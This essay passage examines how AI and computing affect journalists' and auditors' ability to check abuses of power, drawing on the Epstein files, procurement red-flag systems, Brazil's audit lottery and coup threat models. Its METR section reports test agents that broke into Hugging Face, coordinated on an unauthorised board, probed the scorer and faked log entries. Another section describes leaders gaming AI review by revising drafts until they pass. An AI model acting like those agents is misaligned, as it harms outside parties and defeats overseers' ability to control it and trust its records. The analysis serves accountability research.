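Searching the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender with many powerful acquaintances, was a much broader task. In January 2026 the department released about three million pages, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. Healy (2026), in *How The Times Is Digging Into Millions of Pages of Epstein Files*, interviewed four of the New York Times journalists who worked on them. After two weeks, about two dozen people had seen only 2 to 3% of the material. At that pace, seeing all of it would take between 16 months and two years, not counting verification.

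The bottleneck was the disorder of the files, not the cost of reading them by machine. At 500 tokens a page and the prices assumed above, a small model could read three million pages for about $150. The Times had built tools for the release and rehearsed with them every week, but the files were spread over more than 25,000 web pages with broken links, and some files disappeared and reappeared. Engineers needed about ten hours to make most of the documents searchable. *In DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, suggests that the disorder may have been deliberate. Either way, it delayed the search as decoys would have.

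Knowing what to ask was harder. Kirsten Danis, the paper's investigations editor, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that her team started with about 30 names and a list of questions from years of earlier reporting. She compared the rest of the archive to a "vast dark cave" where people find only what they know to look for. BBC reporters avoided common words like "investment" and searched for rarer terms, which return fewer documents to read.

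The Times later built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the files within minutes and cites the documents it used. According to its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, reporters treat the answers as leads and check every finding against the original document. The entry doesn't report how often the leads are wrong or how much the agent misses, so it's hard to say how much work the agent saves. Even a real email may not be enough for a story. Reporters had to use flight logs or other outside records to confirm that a meeting mentioned in an email took place, which took much longer than finding the email.

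### Red flags in public contracts

Governments have the most experience with automatic searches for abuse in public procurement. These searches look for red flags, which are features of a contract that often accompany corruption, such as a single bidder, a very short deadline or an award without a public tender. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), 14 of 40 countries in a 2024 survey used red-flag systems, and three used AI to look for such risks.

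The flags are easy to compute, but many have innocent explanations. A tender may attract a single bidder because only one firm in the region can do the work, or because the ministry wrote the tender badly. The flagged features are also common in Italy. In *Corruption risk indicators in public procurement*, Gara, Iezzi and Siino (2024) of the Bank of Italy's financial intelligence unit applied twelve flags to 2.3 million contract awards from 2018 to mid-2023. About 85% of the awards did not use an open tender, and 53% went directly to a firm the authority had picked. Of the awards with a known number of bids, 55% had only one.

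A flag that applies to 85% of awards shortens the search by at most 15%. Combining flags narrows it further, and Gara and colleagues calculated an overall score to do this, but they could score only about 27% of the awards because the records for the others were incomplete. Around 58% of the 2.1 million tenders lacked information on the award procedure, and a similar share did not name the winner.

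Small authorities left out more information than large ones, and those in central and southern Italy left out more than those in the north. Gara and colleagues conclude that the score may understate the risk in these places. They count three kinds of missing information as flags, which is sensible, because otherwise an official could avoid suspicion by leaving fields empty. But 75% of the awards had no start date and 89% had no end date, so these flags apply to most awards. The Anti-Corruption Compass' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the design of the procurement system, the law and data errors as possible causes of missing information, alongside intentional omission.

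The Italian researchers tested their flags on a confidential list of firms with possible links to organised crime. These firms won 70,676 of the awards, and most of the flags appeared more often on those awards than on the others. But these awards were less likely to lack start and end dates, so missing dates were a misleading flag for this list. The test is useful evidence that flags can narrow a search, although a firm's links to organised crime don't show that its award was corrupt. An outsider couldn't have repeated the test without the list.

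Good test data are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool* by Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) points out that reliable data on who is corrupt are hard to get, and *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), from a project in Ecuador, attributes slow progress in detection to a shortage of labelled cases. The best-known figures come from Mexico, where the OECD reports that a machine learning model trained on 1.54 million contracts recognised 88% of the corrupt ones and 94% of the others. If 1% of those contracts were corrupt and these rates held, the model would flag about 105,000 contracts, and about one in eight of those would be corrupt. That ratio is much better than in the example above, mainly because the assumed rate of abuse is a hundred times higher.

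In *Practices of public procurement and the risk of corrupt behavior* (2021), researchers dropped about 60,000 of 1.6 million Mexican contract records from the same years because of data problems, then used suppliers' names to find the contracts of companies on separate lists. This method depends on the lists being complete, and it would miss a company that had changed its name.

Governments report large results from such systems. In Brazil, according to the OECD, alerts from a tool called ALICE led officials to suspend or cancel tenders worth about €1.5 billion between 2019 and 2022, and the average audit time fell from 400 days to eight. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024), which promotes open procurement data, reports that prosecutors in Kazakhstan used a similar system in 2021 and got 505 illegal tenders worth $331 million cancelled. These figures don't show how many flags were false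 or how many abuses the systems missed.

Ukraine has published more of the steps in between. Its ProZorro system checks tenders against a set of risk indicators, 35 of them when it started, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2018). When a tender triggers one, state auditors decide whether to take a closer look. In one year, according to an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent, there were 3.6 million procurements, and auditors monitored 12,191 tenders and found violations in 8,000. Two-thirds is a high success rate, though a violation of procurement rules need not be corruption. The auditors looked at about one procurement in 300, but these made up a fifth of the money, so they probably concentrated on large tenders. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves the violation rate among the other 3.59 million procurements unknown.

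In Brazil, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the state searched its own records, as it did in China with the Zero Trust system. Köbis and colleagues note that citizens and journalists have to rely on open data, leaks and reports from the public, while officials can also use undisclosed data. But a government may not want its own search to succeed. U4's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, warns that no technology will work if the people in charge of it profit from the corruption. It also reports that several early AI projects ended or failed to grow, for reasons including poor data and lack of money.

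### What makes searching cheaper

Searching takes so much work in the examples above because the records are in no useful order. A checker can order them once and then search them many times. ICIJ makes a leak searchable by converting scanned pages into text and indexing them with free software (ICIJ, *How machine learning is revolutionizing journalism*, 2018). A machine still has to read everything at least once, but every reporter on the project can then use the index.

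Errors in preparing records are more likely when the publisher has no standard format. *A Decade of Public Procurement in Spain* (2026) used a program to extract ten years of contracts from notices in the official gazette. Its ranking of contractors included the tribunal that settles procurement disputes, because the program had read the wrong part of some notices. Fixed fields would make such mistakes rare, and a registration number for each firm would let a program match firms across registers without relying on how their names are spelled.

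Links between records help a reporter search even when nobody has sorted the records. Suppose a payment names a company, the company register lists three directors, and each of them sits on the boards of five other companies. The reporter can follow these links by reading about 20 records, even if the registers contain millions. U4 reports that in Czechia, AI has helped identify long chains of political connections from data on finance and ownership. Following links only works if the reporter has a place to start and nobody has removed the links. In Italy, about 58% of tenders have no named winner, so the trail would end at the first step.

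A tip can narrow a search more than extra computing can. If a clerk tells the reporter that the order dates from one particular month of the past ten years and came from one of the ministry's twenty departments, she has only about 400 of a million records left to check, assuming they are evenly spread, and could read those in a day. If the tip is wrong or malicious, she has lost only that day. A single example can also act as a tip. When reporters working on the Mauritius Leaks, 200,000 files from an offshore law firm, found one useful tax form, a model built by the news site Quartz could look for others like it.

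Members of the public can supply such tips from records that are already open. The BBC's story that the former Prince Andrew appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy began with a listener. Reporters already knew that Andrew was a person of interest, but she found an email by searching the files for initials, shortened names and places, and sent it to the newsroom. Police arrested Andrew in February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

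Newsrooms can each do less work by cooperating, especially if they divide the archive between them. If 100 newsrooms each take a different 1%, they will cover all of it, but if each reads a random 1% without coordinating, they will cover only about 63%, because they will often read the same documents. The Associated Press, CBS, NBC, MS NOW and CNBC shared the search of the Epstein files among hundreds of journalists, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Citizen journalists, citizen sleuths helping to unravel the tangle of Epstein documents* (2026). Sharing tools matters too, because few newsrooms could pay for their own. ICIJ has had about ten people working on its search technology, Computer Weekly reports, and still finds it hard to keep up with large technology companies.

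More people can also mean more false leads. Misread quotations and AI-generated fakes about the Epstein files spread widely on social media, and each one that a newsroom takes seriously wastes time, as a decoy would. Bellingcat, an investigative group with an online community of about 40,000 members, limits this by requiring a link to the source for every claim in its discussion of the files. Once one member has found a document, the others only have to check it.

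## What a checker needs besides compute

The reporter in the road contracts case got her best evidence from a clerk, and she could not have computed it. To restrain the minister, she also needs a rule that treats steering a contract as an abuse, and someone with the power and will to enforce it. More compute helps very little with any of these.

### People who can refuse or report

The officials in the ministry who draft the tender, score the bids and release the payment can each object or talk to a reporter. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials also resist quietly by working slowly on orders they consider unlawful.

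Replacing officials with AI systems removes people who could resist an abuse of power. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against his opponents while appearing to follow the law. With a human staff, he has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give matching reasons, and any of them might leak the plan. With a language model, he can process the same cases and get a plausible justification for each without the officers' cooperation.

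Suppose 40 officials handle the ministry's tenders, and each has a 5% chance of reporting what he sees. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 87%. If an AI system does the work under three aides, the chance drops to 14%, and it may be lower still because the minister will have chosen those three with care. The 87% figure is probably too high, because officials don't decide independently and fear for their jobs can keep a whole office silent.

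An AI system could also refuse illegal orders. Forethought describes a proposal called law-following AI, under which developers would train government systems to obey the law and not just instructions. Its supporters still have to decide which laws should count and how a system should judge whether an action would break them. Outsiders would also need to confirm that the ministry's system has this training, which is as hard as ruling out a secret loyalty.

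### Logs in place of witnesses

One advantage AI systems have over officials is that they produce written records as they work. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and other AI systems can scan these records for suspicious behaviour. A ministry run by software could therefore leave better evidence than one run by people, if someone keeps the records and lets outsiders read them.

Government contracts often forbid the companies that supply AI models to retain any data, so those companies can't check how agencies use them. Forethought therefore proposes that US law require agencies to log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. It also wants automatic alerts to a court or a congressional committee when a system behaves suspiciously, more auditors for national security uses, and a right for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress. Congress could attach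 such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year. Forethought concedes that some of these rules might slow the adoption of AI, which is a disadvantage for a democracy with foreign rivals.

Some countries already have rules for public-sector AI. Peterson lists Canada's directive on automated decision-making, the British standard for recording the use of algorithms, the Dutch government's algorithm register and the European Union's AI Act. The Canadian directive and the British standard are policies of the executive, which could withdraw them without a vote in parliament. The AI Act is binding law and requires automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or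 national security purposes.

The reporter could learn from a register that the ministry uses an AI system to write tenders, but she needs the instructions somebody typed into it for one particular road. Even a complete log of the ministry's system wouldn't show that a minister's aide had written the tender at home with an open-weight model and pasted in the result. A stricter rule could require a drafting log with every tender and let a losing firm challenge any award without one. A missing log would then count against the ministry, and the reporter wouldn't have to prove that it had ever existed.

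### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, send two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

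The investigators received a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person working full time would need about a century to read them all. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

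From this material they established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, took part in the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They reconstructed the order of events and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. No outsider could have learned the motive from Hugging Face's side alone, because it appeared only in the agents' messages and reasoning.

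They also tested whether the logs were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But at least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked as small experiments, and METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. A logging law would have to prevent a system from altering its own logs.

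Even with access, METR still needed compute. It used roughly $400,000 worth, which OpenAI supplied for free, and AI agents did most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The model METR used for most of this work was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and handed over the larger set after METR pointed out gaps. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent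 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and one called for laws that force companies to submit to inquiries after severe incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires, including the ability to run every model involved and search its training data.

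### When every step is lawful

Suppose the reporter gets all the ministry's logs and finds no broken rule. The tender required experience with a rare type of road surface, only Alder had that experience, and the ministry scored every bid according to its published criteria. It could even attach a cryptographic proof of the scoring. Whether the requirement was an abuse depends on whether the road needed that surface and why the ministry asked for it. An engineer can help judge whether the road needed it. A court would have to judge the ministry's reasons, or voters would if the law allows ministers that much freedom.

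Real tenders raise the same difficulty. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan's 2008 study of Brazilian towns, describes a call for bids on a sports complex in Caculé. Bidders needed at least R$100,000 in capital and a certain quality certificate, and only one firm qualified. Either condition could be sensible. The corruption became clear when it emerged that the firm had paid kickbacks to the mayor. To count such cases, Ferraz and Finan had to define corruption. They included rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated bills, but not mere bad administration. They also had an independent assistant classify the audit reports, to check their own reading.

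Peterson argues that AI could make lawful-looking abuse more common. Language models give uncertain answers, so a government that uses them for official decisions needs a review procedure that turns each answer into a pass or a flag, with fixed thresholds and standard reasons. As more decisions go through this procedure, people can review a smaller share of them individually, so the government has to standardise the review further, increasing what Peterson calls its "codification". A later leader with worse intentions inherits the procedure and can learn how it works by revising drafts until they pass.

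Suppose one draft in 10,000 would pass the review, weaken some check on the leader and stay in force long enough to matter. With 20 drafts at each of 100 offices, the leader has about an 18% chance of finding at least one such draft. With 200 drafts at each, the chance is about 86%. This search is like the reporter's, but the leader runs it and has the compute.

In the model, a leader can also break the law openly, and codification makes this less likely to succeed because overseers notice departures from a standard procedure more easily. The benefit shrinks as codification rises. Meanwhile the chance of successful lawful-looking abuse grows:

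chance = 1 − e^−(b + v × x × s)

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, s is the degree of codification from 0 to 1, v measures how easily insiders can exploit the procedure, and b is the risk without any AI. The table uses invented numbers, with b = 0, v = 0.5, x = 0.8 and a 40% chance of successful open abuse when nothing is codified (s = 0). That chance is proportional to (1 − s)².

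| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 26% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Total risk is lowest at a codification of about 0.54 and rises beyond that point. If AI review covered only a fifth of decisions, the minimum would be 9%, at a codification of about 0.88. In this model, automation makes open violations rarer by pushing the government towards more codification, which also increases the abuse that passes every check. Without that push, automation need not make open violations rarer.

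Peterson has no data, and the result depends on his assumptions. Clear rules can also shrink the grey area in which lawful-looking abuse is possible. In a variant that allows for this, the turning point can disappear if the grey area shrinks fast enough. But wording that gets past review in one agency may also work in others that use similar tools, in which case the formula would underestimate the risk.

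In a version of the model that separates records for outside overseers from standard approval criteria that insiders can learn, the criteria cause the harm and better records reduce the risk, so he doesn't recommend keeping fewer records. A government can limit the harm by capping how many drafts officials may submit, keeping reviewers separate from the people who carry out decisions, and reversing bad decisions quickly. It can't keep the criteria secret, as a newspaper can with its own tests, because people have a right to know the rules that officials apply to them. So the reporter will often have to argue that a decision was an abuse even though it followed the rules, and the same records may persuade some readers but not others.

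### When exposure deters

A minister who weighs the risks will refrain from an abuse if

p × L > G

where G is what he gains, L is what he loses if he is punished, and p is the chance of punishment. The last of these is the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on it.

Suppose the minister gains €1 million from a steered contract, and a conviction would be as bad for him as losing €5 million. He is deterred if the chance of punishment exceeds 20%. If the reporter has a 30% chance of exposing him and prosecutors act on half of such exposures, his chance of punishment is 15%. His expected loss is €750,000, so he goes ahead. If better tools raise her chance to 60%, his expected loss doubles to €1.5 million and steering the contract is no longer worth it, so in this range easier checking does restrain power.

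Now suppose he appoints a friendly prosecutor who acts on one exposure in twenty. Even if the reporter exposes him every time, his expected loss is only €250,000. A conviction would have to cost him more than €20 million to deter him, and better tools for the reporter would not change that.

The chance in the formula is the minister's own estimate. A good reporter will not deter him if he wrongly thinks that nobody is looking, and he will behave better than he needs to if he overestimates her.

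### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil tested a large part of this argument. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It invited the press and political parties to watch the draw. The agency in charge, the CGU, sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for one to two weeks. They went through the accounts, inspected building works and took complaints from residents. The CGU then sent its report to prosecutors and the town council, and released a summary to the media and online. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns.

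The auditors needed no special computing power because they had a legal right to the accounts and could inspect sites in person. In São Francisco do Conde, a firm charged R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The firm had no construction experience and had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work. The mayor later received an apartment worth R$600,000 from the firm that won the contract. In Capelinha, the town hall had receipts for R$166,000 of medical goods, but the stock register had no entry for them. AI could produce more convincing receipts today, but auditors could still check whether the goods were in the storeroom.

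The lottery also decided which towns the CGU audited before the October 2004 election and which it audited afterwards, so Ferraz and Finan could fairly compare 373 mayors eligible for a second term. On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, according to *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, a summary by the research network EGAP. But voters responded to what the auditors found. Mayors with two corrupt violations in their reports had a 7-point lower chance of re-election than equally corrupt mayors audited after the election, and with three violations the chance was almost 14 points lower.

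Local radio mattered as well. For mayors with two violations, the chance of re-election fell by 11 points in towns with one radio station. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates policies, puts the drop at 3.7 points for equally corrupt mayors in towns without one. Where there was a local station, a clean report raised a mayor's chance of re-election by 17 points. Stations weren't assigned by lottery, so towns with and without them may differ in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for several such differences. The CGU did the same checking in both kinds of town, but much less of what it found reached voters in towns without a station.

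These effects are modest as a deterrent. Being caught twice lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven points, from about 41% to 34%. If a second term were worth R$1 million to him, he would lose R$70,000 in expected value, which is little compared with the profit on the São Francisco do Conde road. Elections do seem to restrain mayors somewhat. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% less than those who couldn't.

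Fear of prosecution appears to have done more to reduce corruption. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns that the lottery had picked before with towns picked for the first time. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, but corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited towns. Those towns were also 20% more likely to have faced legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction. Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' behavior to attribute 72% of the decline to fear of legal consequences, and much less to better candidates or to voters removing bad mayors.

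Mayors probably learned from the audits how likely another one was. Towns with local media reduced corruption by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that the CGU audited, even though they had not been inspected themselves. Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors had learned to hide corruption better. They also found no decline in mismanagement, perhaps because fear of prosecution doesn't improve competence.

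In a sample of reports, auditors found that towns had diverted 30% of the audited money, so an 8% decline would still leave 27.6% diverted. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, a 10% rise in the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, and a 10% rise in legal costs would reduce it by 9.8%. The simulations assume that mayors would react to larger changes as they did to the ones in the data.

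Audits have not had the same effect everywhere. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis and others (2015), in which audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption briefly, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Politicians there could anticipate the audits, while in Brazil the lottery surprised them. In another Brazilian experiment, the CGU told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, which supports the idea that the expected risk of an audit changes behaviour. A separate study found less corruption in Brazilian towns that had a state court.

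In all the Brazilian cases, a federal agency checked mayors who controlled neither the agency nor the federal courts. The results are weak evidence about whether audits can constrain a national leader who can dismiss the auditors and appoint the judges.

### A seizure of power that finishes first

Exposure has to come in time to matter. Ferraz and Finan could measure the effect on voters only because reports published after the October 2004 election could not influence it. A mayor exposed late can still go to prison, and expecting that may restrain him earlier. But late exposure does nothing against someone who already controls the courts.

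Suppose a group plans to seize a country and has a 70% chance of finishing before anyone exposes and stops it. It gains G and escapes punishment if it succeeds, and loses L if it fails. The threat of punishment deters the group only if 0.3 × L exceeds 0.7 × G, so L must be more than 2.3 times G. At a 95% chance of success, L must be more than 19 times G. No court can impose a penalty that large, so the threat of exposure does little to restrain people who expect to win.

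AI may shorten the time available for checking. Forethought's report on coups notes that past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when they kept other forces from intervening, and that AI could develop new weapons without workers who might report it. Cotra, who also took part in METR's inquiry, warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a company's short lead could become very large if AI speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month outside audit would miss as much progress as now takes two and a half years, and its findings might describe a system that the company had long since replaced. This possibility depends on how fast AI research accelerates.

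Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access to the strongest systems, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Both requirements need an outside body to verify compliance before a dangerous system is in use.

Requiring approval in advance avoids the race, because nothing can go ahead until the checker has finished. Forethought proposes that several people should have to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and that no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup. A slow checker then causes delay, which a government may find intolerable in a war or a crisis. The South Korean commanders judged their orders on the spot, without an investigation or compute, and a military that replaced them with AI would need some other way to stop an unlawful order within minutes.

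A secret is also easier to keep for a few weeks than for several years. Forethought expects tools that help citizens share reliable information to do little against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons, but thinks they could matter a great deal when a leader slowly removes the limits on his power. A slow takeover gives the reporter time to search and gives courts and voters several chances to respond. Its individual steps are also more likely to meet every procedural requirement.
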